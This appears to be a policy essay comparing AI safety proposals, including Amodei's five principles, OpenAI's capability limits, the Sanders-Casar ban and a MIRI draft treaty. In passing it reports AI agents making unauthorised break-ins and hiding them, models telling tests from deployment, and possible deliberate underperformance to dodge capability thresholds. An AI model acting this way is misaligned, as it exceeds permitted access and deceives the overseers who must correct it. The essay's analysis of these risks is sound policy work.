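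Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), argue that developers need not end up in such a race. They give five conditions that make cooperation more likely, each corresponding to a number in the games above. Developers are more likely to cooperate when they trust one another (a high p), gain a lot if everyone is careful (the 3), and lose a lot if everyone rushes (the 1). It also helps if a lone rusher gains little (the 4 or the 2) and a careful developer loses little when its rival rushes (the 0). Raising that 0 to 0.5 in the assurance game, for example by sharing the results of safety research, lowers the trust A needs to cooperate from one half to one third.

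They suggest correcting mistaken beliefs about rivals, doing research together, opening companies to oversight and rewarding those that meet high standards. This is a good argument against the claim that only a law can help, but a weaker argument against having a law. Oversight works better when a company cannot refuse it, and a government is well placed to reduce what a company gains by rushing when others don't.

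### Harm to outsiders, and who should decide

The games count only what happens to the developers. Most of the people a dangerous model could hurt do not own, run or work for an AI company. Suppose that releasing a model three months early earns its developer $1 billion and carries a 1 percent risk of $300 billion in damage to others. The expected damage is $3 billion, three times the gain, but a developer that expects to pay little of it will release the model anyway, even without a competitor. Two developers that trust each other might be careful about their own losses and still impose too much risk on everyone else.

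According to the Indian Express, Amodei warned in his September essay that within six to twelve months, sufficiently capable misaligned agents could create lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That was one executive's judgement, but the break-ins at Hugging Face and the Australian health portal had already shown that outsiders can be victims.

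Liability law is the usual way to make companies pay for harm to others, and Amodei wants to keep it alongside regulation. It works if the victims can prove who caused the damage and the company can afford to pay, so it works badly for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. Compensation also cannot undo a loss of human control. These risks are the strongest reason for rules that apply before the damage happens.

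Others object to letting a few executives and their investors decide how fast to build a technology that could change or endanger everyone's life, because the public cannot vote them out. When Sanders introduced his bill, he said that "a handful of Big Tech CEOs" must not write their own rules, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. OpenAI accepts part of this argument, since its post says that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

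This argument supports public control more than it supports any particular rule. Elected officials may decide to regulate very little, as the Trump administration has. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) reports that Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licences for new models. Someone who objects only to companies deciding for the public would have to accept that choice. To argue that it is wrong, they would also have to show that the danger is serious and that the companies cannot contain it themselves.

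### Amodei's five principles

In an essay published on 30 November, Amodei rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first and that AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He proposes a law that would apply only to frontier developers and have five elements, which Diario TI describes in detail.

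A company would have to do a risk assessment of a new frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security when it starts training the model, when it starts using it internally, and when it releases it. It would also have to report serious incidents. Including internal use would close a large gap, because a model can help with AI research or attack other computers before it is released.

Government agencies or licensed outside testers would test and audit models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. Regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The American and British institutes created in 2023 lacked that power.

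Every frontier developer would have to admit **embedded evaluators**, outside experts with access similar to an employee's. Amodei compares this to how supervisors oversee banks. In terms of the games, these evaluators would raise the chance of catching a company that rushes and give companies a reason to trust their rivals.

One proposed rule would slow AI self-improvement by making a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model before using that model to advance the next frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. Freedom Bunker reports that people would use the time to study the new model before it helped to build another, and that Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from getting out of control.

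**Pacing.** Regulators would block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power. He would leave the thresholds to a qualified agency, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and suggests no values himself.

The waiting period is the most specific of the five. Even if building a model took no time, a 90-day wait would allow about four generations a year, each helping to build the next, and a 60-day wait would allow about six. The previous model could also keep doing research during each wait. The rule would therefore prevent a sudden chain of ever faster improvements, but it would not necessarily make progress slower than it is now. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, told TechCrunch that nothing in the plan would stop AI progress "from dramatically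 accelerating from where it is today", as Common Dreams (2026) reports. He is right unless the agency regularly uses its power to extend the wait.

A law would also have to define "much more capable", or a company could improve its models in many small steps and never have to wait. The exemption for safety work would need limits too, because some research, such as work on making models follow instructions more reliably, makes them both safer and more useful.

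Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, object to judging models case by case. According to Common Dreams, they believe that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model may become, so companies would continue as before, but with official approval. If they are right, a dangerous model could pass both the tests and the pacing rule. The waiting period would still apply, because it depends on a model's capability and not on whether anyone has found it dangerous.

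Some critics doubt Anthropic more than the plan. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with many of the proposals but points out that the only federal bill the company has promoted was much weaker. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's note on that draft, says it would require tests, safety plans, incident reports and regular reviews by outside evaluators. The government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster that would cause more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek to halt the model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to do so.

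The draft would also override some state laws on AI, whereas Amodei's essay asks for a federal law that leaves states free to go further. Amodei says he will make his five principles one of his top priorities. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will continue to oppose strong laws, and he suggests testing this by writing the bill the essay describes and seeing whether the company supports it.

### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

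OpenAI's post, published on the same day as Amodei's essay, sets out two principles. One is a limit on how much smarter than people AI may become, which would loosen as safety techniques improved and human abilities grew. Altman and Brockman think this limit would be necessary even if alignment succeeded, because something vastly beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control. The other is a series of capability thresholds. A developer could pass each one only after showing that it had sufficient safeguards. For the first threshold, OpenAI wants the test to focus on whether people can still monitor what a model does, since more capable models have become harder to monitor.

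The company suggests measuring capability mainly by perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ", together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. At each point in a passage the model gives a probability to every token that might come next, and the score depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came:

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

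Here N is the number of tokens and p₁, p₂ and so on are those probabilities. Suppose a passage has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product is 1/256, its fourth root is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity.

This yardstick has several advantages. It takes little compute to calculate, developers can track it during training, and it keeps improving after a model gets a perfect score on an ordinary benchmark. It also measures what a model has learned more directly than training compute does, so a model would not fall below the threshold just because it was trained with a more efficient algorithm.

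Perplexities are hard to compare between companies. They depend on the test passage, and a model trained on that passage will score too well. They also depend on how each model divides text into tokens. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/16, while another splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4. Both gave the whole word the same probability, but the first has a perplexity of 16 and the second 4. Developers could correct for the difference in tokens by calculating the score per character, but they would also need to use the same secret passages.

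Perplexity also doesn't measure much of what makes a finished model capable. After the initial training, developers improve models by rewarding them for solving problems and by letting them reason for longer and use tools. These changes don't necessarily make a model better at predicting ordinary text, and some make it worse. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in their ability to break into a computer. A developer might also make its model predict badly on purpose to stay below a threshold.

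The most awkward problem is that OpenAI wants to limit AI relative to people, but perplexity has no useful human level for comparison. Buck Shlegeris, Fabien Roger and colleagues found in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022) that people were worse at predicting the next token than even quite small models of the time, which were clearly not superintelligent. Regulators would have to use the other tests to find out how a model with a given perplexity compared with people.

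OpenAI has started publishing its own perplexity scores to encourage a shared measure. *Racing to the Precipice* describes how information of this kind can lead closely matched rivals to cut safety, because they learn how strong the others are but not how careful. A shared measure of monitorability would be more reassuring, but OpenAI has not said how to calculate one.

The proposal also leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it, and what would happen to one that did not, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. In 2023 OpenAI proposed an international authority with powers to inspect. Altman calls the new limits "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Without an enforcer, shared standards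 might help developers in the assurance game, but in the original game each would still gain by breaking them.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, introduced it in the House the next day. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several current employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, support the bill.

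The definition of superintelligence in Sanders and Casar's proposed ban changed within weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary from early September, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. This would have made it illegal to build a model that only equalled people at many things, and some existing models might have qualified. The version of 23 September requires a system to exceed human performance across most domains. Both versions also include any system that could disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

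The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify the system's own functions. *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* (2026), from the Hong Kong news site HK01, adds evading shutdown, making unauthorised cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement. This ban could affect companies long before anyone builds a superintelligence, since OpenAI's agents have already carried out unauthorised cyberattacks.

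The bill would pause advanced AI development while a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was set up. The Standard reports that the House version covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that the head of the department would adjust every year. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or deploy any that they had not yet released. The EU uses the same threshold for systemic risk, and GPT-4 probably passed it, but the EU allows developers to continue working on models above it. A ban on fine-tuning could prevent a company from correcting a fault in a model already in use, unless the law made an exception for repairs.

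The pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules, so its length would depend largely on the president, who would appoint the department's head. A president could prolong the pause by filling the posts slowly, or shorten it by filling them quickly and issuing weak rules.

After the pause, developers would have to submit plans before building an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). Company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and other employees could be barred from the industry for ten. The government could dissolve a company and seize its assets. If companies expected to be caught, few would expect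 to gain more from rushing than they would lose under these penalties.

### How the proposals compare

| | Amodei's principles | OpenAI's limits | Sanders-Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it would forbid | Training, using or releasing models with unacceptable risks or too little safety for their capability; using a much more capable new model to build the next for 60 to 90 days | Passing a capability threshold without sufficient safeguards; exceeding people by more than an agreed amount | Superintelligence and systems with precursor characteristics, permanently; other advanced development until new rules exist |
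| Who would enforce it | Government agencies, with licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Nobody named | A new cabinet-level department, with criminal penalties |
| What remains undefined | The capability thresholds and how much safety is enough for each | The first limit, how to measure monitorability, and the penalty | How to test whether a system exceeds people in most domains, and how long the pause would last |

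Amodei's plan and the bill would both change the game as the penalty of 2 does, because a company that rushed could lose the benefit of rushing. They differ over whether superintelligence should be legal if its developer can show that it is safe. Amodei thinks that companies can build very capable AI safely if they have enough time. Sanders and Casar do not want anyone to build a superintelligence, whatever safeguards it has. OpenAI's limits fall between these positions. They would restrict how far AI could exceed people at any given time, even if it was perfectly aligned, but they could be raised later.

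None of the three avoids the problem that Westover and Sheffield describe. Even under the bill's permanent ban, an official would have to decide whether a new system exceeded people in most domains, and the official's department would approve advanced models one at a time once the pause ended. Only the pause works without anyone judging how dangerous a model is, because it relies on training compute. That makes it the easiest of these rules to enforce but also the bluntest, since it would stop harmless models along with dangerous ones.

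The bill was still in committee in early November. HK01 reports that the Democrats won both houses in the elections of 3 November, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original sponsors, asked her party the next day to make a pause and a ban its priority from the first day of the new session. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Trump could veto this bill or one based on Amodei's principles, and Congress would need two-thirds of the votes in each house to override him. OpenAI and its rivals could adopt shared limits without Congress, if competition law allowed it.

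## The case for an international agreement

Even the Sanders-Casar bill, the strictest of these proposals, would leave developers in China free to carry on. A country's own rules may not protect it from AI that other countries build. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, point out that people can use foreign models, and that the effects of accidents and misuse cross borders. Australia had no power over how OpenAI trained or tested the agent that broke into its health data portal.

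Companies can also move their work to wherever the rules are lightest. This is a weaker argument for an international agreement on frontier AI than on most industries, because few countries have enough advanced chips, and the United States has far more than any other. An American ban would be hard to escape, but it would give rivals time to catch up. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped and nobody else did, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

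Governments know that strict rules can put their own companies at a disadvantage to foreign rivals, so they regulate those companies lightly, as France, Germany and Italy tried to do in the 2023 negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Ho and colleagues expect the pressure to do this to grow as AI becomes more valuable. An international agreement would let each government regulate its developers knowing that its rivals had to do the same.

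### Two public appeals

The journalist and Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. Its signatories want governments to agree by the end of 2026 to prohibit certain AI behaviours and uses, and to enforce the prohibitions. The organisers' examples include letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons and releasing, without controls, agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure. They do not endorse any particular red line, and would leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Like Hinton, they think even hostile governments share an interest in avoiding disaster, and so could accept a short list of prohibitions.

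Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) reports that the first signatories were more than 200 people, including Hinton and nine other Nobel laureates, and 70 organisations. By July 2026, more than 300 people and 90 organisations had signed. They include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's head of information security, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and Z.ai, the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu. People on both sides of the race rarely sign the same demand, though agreeing that there should be red lines is easier than agreeing where to draw them. Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Nobel laureates and other experts asked for a treaty on one red line, the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear weapons operations.

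The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published the Superintelligence Statement on 22 October 2025. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 names that day, and the AI Safety Newsletter later reported over 50,000. The signatories include Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry, former Trump aide Steve Bannon, Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff Mike Mullen.

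The institute released an American poll at the same time. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that 64 percent of respondents opposed developing superintelligence before scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, and that 5 percent supported the unregulated status quo. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95 percent of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence, but the 95 percent who did not support the status quo must include people who want only somewhat more regulation and people with no opinion. The statement is a single sentence that does not mention a treaty, and its signatories could still disagree about who should impose the ban and how.

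### Certifying countries

Robert Trager and eleven colleagues proposed a relatively mild design in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), a report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards for how countries oversee their AI developers, check whether each country had put the standards into law and enforced them, and certify the countries that had. Because it would certify jurisdictions rather than companies or models, its inspectors would deal mainly with national regulators and have less need to see companies' secrets.

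Certified countries would penalize uncertified ones through trade, by refusing to import products from them that contain AI or were made with it. They could also refuse to sell those countries AI chips. Both refusals could be conditions of certification, so a member that kept trading in these goods with an uncertified country would lose its own certification.

The model for such an agreement comes from aviation and banking. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits national air safety regulators, and governments can close their airspace to airlines from countries that fall short. The Financial Action Task Force assesses countries' laws against money laundering. Ho and colleagues note that many countries that are not full members follow its standards because they think it is in their interest.

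Certification works best against a country that depends on the members' markets more than the members depend on its products. An airline from a small country, for example, cannot do without foreign airports. If the United States or China refused to join, the members would have to give up much of the world's best AI and many goods made with it. Customs officers would also struggle to tell whether an uncertified model had written some of the software in a car. The scheme covers only civilian AI, so it would not restrict military projects. Certification could stop developers from moving to countries with lax rules, but it could do little about a race between the two leading powers unless both had already decided to join.

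### Four institutions

Ho and colleagues, including Trager, Bengio, and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, describe four institutions that governments could combine or build from existing bodies.

A **Commission on Frontier AI** would assess what advanced AI can do and how dangerous it is, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate change. Governments that agree about a danger should find it easier to agree on a remedy. But there was far less research on the risks of advanced AI than on climate change, where the 234 scientists who wrote a recent IPCC assessment could draw on 14,000 papers. Governments might also push the commission's experts towards convenient conclusions. The scientific panel that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025 is close to this model.

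An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check compliance. The checks could be as light as those of the Paris climate agreement, under which countries report on themselves, or as intrusive as inspections of large data centres. Countries are harder to persuade to accept more intrusive checks. International bodies also tend to set standards slowly, while a frontier model can be out of date within a year. A small group of leading countries could move faster, but might then find it harder to persuade others to accept rules they had no part in writing.

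The third proposal, a **Frontier AI Collaborative**, would buy or develop advanced AI and share it with countries that cannot afford to build their own, much as Gavi, the vaccine alliance, negotiates bulk purchases for poor countries. Access could be a reward for accepting safety rules. Countries would also have less reason to rush, because falling behind would be less frightening. But a general-purpose model good enough to attract members might also help somebody make a weapon, and wider access would make it harder to keep the model from spreading.

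Finally, an **AI Safety Project** would be a joint research laboratory modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, the international fusion project in France. It would have its own engineers, a great deal of computing power, and agreed access to leading developers' models. Its researchers would work on making AI reliable and hard to misuse. Companies may refuse access because they fear someone will copy their weights. Ho and colleagues reply that some tests only require sending questions to a model. Research on a model's inner workings does need the weights, they add, but not necessarily those of the newest model. The laboratory could also draw scarce safety researchers away from the companies, where they are closest to the systems they study, although joint appointments would help.

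Only the governance organisation could restrain a developer, and only if governments gave it rules to enforce. The other three would make an agreement easier to reach or more useful to its members. Ho and colleagues leave open whether any of the four would work.

### A draft treaty to prevent superintelligence

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for many years. They consider standards and licences inadequate because nobody, including a regulator, knows how to align a superintelligence. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence until somebody does, which they think could take decades. The idea of a treaty to limit compute is older than their draft. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) already drew on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The institute's draft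 is unusually detailed, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each.

Article I forbids members to develop superintelligence or to allow anything that materially advances towards it. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test an AI for that ability, so the draft treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Article III creates an Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, which decides by consensus. A technical body runs the system from day to day. Its director-general can change a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

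Article IV sets the limits on training:

| Compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Only with approval, under monitoring and with methods from an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training for a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |

In the middle band, a developer would have to show the technical body its code and data, then get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The body could make exceptions for uses it considered safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology. The prohibition starts at a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Meta used 38 times that lower amount of compute to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. Companies could keep running such models but could do only limited retraining.

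Articles V to VII deal with chips. The owner of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared facility open to inspectors. Each country would have 120 days to find and register its clusters, and would have to update the register at least every 90 days. Countries would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Broken chips would still count until the technical body certified their destruction.

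The number 16 follows from the training limits. An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low precision that some developers use for training, so 16 of them running at half their capacity perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. At that rate, a cheat with one unregistered cluster could reach the lower limit of 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴.

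The technical body would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Members could normally sell chips only to other members, which would give countries a reason to join. Inspectors, cameras and power measurements would help the body tell whether chips were training a new model or running an existing one. If inspectors could not tell, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

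Article VIII restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on more efficient chips. The authors dislike this but think a compute limit would not last without it, because the compute needed to reach a given capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, a developer within a 10²⁴ FLOP limit could match a model that now takes 81 times as much compute, or about twice what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Under Article IX, each country would penalize forbidden research, and American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and track where they worked. Such monitoring is conceivable because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, by the authors' estimate. They admit that a few people with a new idea and ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

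Under Article X, members would share intelligence, offer whistleblowers asylum and allow up to 20 inspections a year of suspected sites in each country, at 24 hours' notice. A member accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself under Article XI. If the Council found a violation, it could make the member give up hardware, or call for sanctions. Article XII allows members to take "protective actions" against anyone working towards superintelligence, including countries that never joined. They would normally try sanctions and visa bans first, but could then use hacking for sabotage, seize chips and, as a last resort, launch military strikes on data centres. The attacking state would have to publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

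The remaining articles cover changes to the agreement and withdrawal from it. The technical body would test permitted models to see whether the limits needed revising (Article XIII), and the Council could amend the text (Article XIV). A member could leave with 12 months' notice but would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters (Article XV).

The draft's weakest point is inspection of the two countries that matter most. The Council approves inspections by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, from which Scher and colleagues borrowed the idea, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council vote to stop it. The draft partly makes up for this by having each power gather its own intelligence on the other. But if one found a secret project, the other could veto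 any joint response, and acting alone might mean attacking a nuclear-armed state.

Events have also weakened one of the draft's assumptions. The draft lets companies keep running existing models because in August 2025 those models did not seem able to contribute much to AI research. It says that once models could do so, inspectors would have to control what people used them for as well as how companies trained new ones. METR's estimate that AI assistance has considerably sped up progress at Anthropic suggests that this point is close, if not already past. A treaty signed now would probably need more intrusive checks than the draft describes.

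### Nuclear inspectors, CERN and the ozone layer

In 2023, OpenAI compared the AI authority it proposed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and Guterres supported a similar body. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared facilities, mostly under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. Its inspectors can do this because a nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are scarce, radioactive and take large plants to produce. Advanced AI chips are also scarce and come from few factories. But the compute needed for a given model has been falling by about two-thirds a year, with no similar fall in the uranium needed for a bomb. A thief could also copy a model's weights, which is impossible with uranium.

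The Non-Proliferation Treaty was also an easier political bargain than an AI agreement would be. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and got access to civil nuclear technology, while the five recognised nuclear powers kept their arsenals. An AI agreement would have to restrain the leaders first. A closer precedent is START I, the 1991 treaty that limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 deployed warheads each and led to hundreds of inspections in its first few years. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has also survived failures. India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs without joining, and North Korea left. Scher and colleagues think the world could not survive even one such failure with superintelligence.

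CERN succeeded for reasons that mostly do not apply to frontier AI. Twelve European countries founded it in 1954 because the accelerators physicists wanted were too expensive for any one country. Its discoveries had little direct commercial or military value, so members lost nothing by publishing them. No company was racing to build a bigger accelerator. Frontier AI is also expensive, but private investors are eager to pay for it, and the results are valuable to companies and armies. A joint laboratory for safety research would be more like CERN, because much of what it learned would be worth sharing with everyone. Unlike CERN, a joint laboratory meant to end the race by building frontier AI itself would need governments to ban its competitors.

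The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and every UN member state has joined it. A small number of companies made most of the chemicals, and the largest, DuPont, came to support limits as it developed substitutes. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that had not joined, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Frontier AI is also built by a small number of companies, and an agreement to regulate it could include similar trade restrictions and a similar fund.

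An AI agreement would lack an incentive that supported the agreement to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals. American officials calculated in the 1980s that the phase-out would benefit the United States even if no other country took part, mainly by preventing skin cancer. A country that stops developing frontier AI alone gets much less protection and may lose its lead. There is also disagreement about whether AI has adequate substitutes for superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute says that AI built for particular tasks, such as those in medicine or energy, could provide most of what people want from superintelligence, but companies that expect superintelligence to do nearly all human work are unlikely to agree.

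### Abuse of power and lost benefits

An authority that can shut down data centres and track researchers could help a government silence critics or hold back foreign competitors. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan creates this risk but think the present course is more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. They point out that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research. They suggest giving the new authorities narrow powers and making their work transparent.

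This argument is a good answer to someone who wants no rules, but a weaker one to someone who prefers national law. Amodei's plan would also put companies under public oversight, without giving Washington and Beijing a veto over everyone else's AI. Other members of the proposed treaty could only recommend amendments. Either the United States or China could also block a Council finding that it had itself misused a protective action. Adding members to the Council and letting it decide by majority would reduce the danger but make the two powers less likely to sign. Certification is safer in this respect because at worst it can cut off a country's trade.

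During a halt, the world would also go without whatever better AI could have done. The draft reduces this loss by keeping existing models in use and exempting research for particular purposes such as drug discovery. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely a disaster is and how long the halt lasts. About 60 million people die each year, so if superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, a ten-year halt would mean 600 million lives lost. A 10 percent chance of extinction, the figure that Scher and colleagues use, means an expected loss of 800 million of the roughly 8 billion people alive today. On these assumptions, the halt is worth it if it removes the risk completely. If the risk is only 1 percent, the expected loss is 80 million, and a halt of more than 16 months would lose more lives than it saves.

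Counting future generations would favour a longer halt, and so would assuming that superintelligence prevents fewer deaths. But research during the halt has to reduce the risk enough to justify the delay. If ten years of research only halved the 10 percent risk, the halt would save 400 million lives, but 600 million people would die whom superintelligence would have saved. Scher and colleagues want a long halt because they think alignment is very hard, but the harder it is, the less certain it is that researchers will solve it before governments lose patience with the halt.

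## What scientists could do together to keep AI under control

Scientists can start on the research that a halt is meant to allow without waiting for a treaty. In 2023, Hinton hoped that they would work on it together. Since then, researchers from rival companies and countries have taken on four tasks: agreeing on what the evidence shows, deciding which problems to study first, testing models jointly, and advising governments on limits.

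Good research could weaken the race even if no government acted on it. In the numerical example of two developers, each gained one point by rushing, whatever the other did. Suppose scientists published a safety method that cut the burden of being careful by 1.5 points. A careful developer would score 4.5 instead of 3 if its rival was careful, and 1.5 instead of 0 if its rival rushed. Rushing would still score 4 or 1, so both developers would choose to be careful without any law. If the method cut the burden by only half a point, rushing would still score higher, and somebody would have to make the developers use the method.

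### Agreeing on the evidence

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Bengio, grew out of the Bletchley summit. Its second full edition appeared on 3 February 2026. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists Hinton, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Yi Zeng among its more than 100 expert contributors. An adviser was nominated by each of 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU, but the experts had full discretion over the content, according to the report. Governments have more control over the IPCC's climate reports because they approve each summary line by line. That makes the IPCC slower but gives governments less room to disown its conclusions. The US government backed the first edition of the AI report in 2025 but declined to back the second.

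The experts asked what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how people can manage them. They made no policy recommendations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. They found that AI had kept improving rapidly, especially in mathematics, coding and working autonomously (PR Newswire, 2026). Their main conclusion, according to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, was that safety practices were not keeping up.

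One reason is that models had become better at telling a test from real use, so good behaviour in a test was weaker evidence of good behaviour afterwards. The experts disagreed about how likely people were to lose control of AI. They thought the systems of the time could not yet escape human control but were getting better at some of the skills that escaping would take. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and tried to hide it. OpenAI regained control of them, so the incident did not refute the experts, but it suggests that a yearly report can quickly fall out of date. Bengio's team has published shorter updates between editions for this reason.

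The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers more subjects. Its job, according to the UN, is to summarise existing research once a year. The UN chose its 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, AP (2026) reports. Two are American and two are Chinese. The General Assembly appointed them on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, said her country would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The panel has no authority over AI, so the American objection makes more sense as a worry about what the panel might lead to.

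The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first findings on 1 July. The central warning on its *Preliminary Report* page is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The members argue that policymakers need evidence, but that by the time it is clear, it may be too late to act. dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* reports that the panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and growing evidence of cases where they had not. According to NDTV's *UN Report Sees Enormous Potential Benefits And Big Risks From AI*, the panel also concluded that most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

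This agrees closely with the International AI Safety Report but does not independently confirm it, because Bengio also co-chairs the panel (with Maria Ressa) and both groups review the same research. The panel is more useful for giving countries without frontier developers a part in the assessment.

The panel's standing is less secure than the February vote suggests. РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) reports that in November a committee of the General Assembly approved a Russian draft resolution supporting the panel and the UN's yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that both the United States and the European Union objected, although European countries had voted to appoint the panel.

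### Setting research priorities

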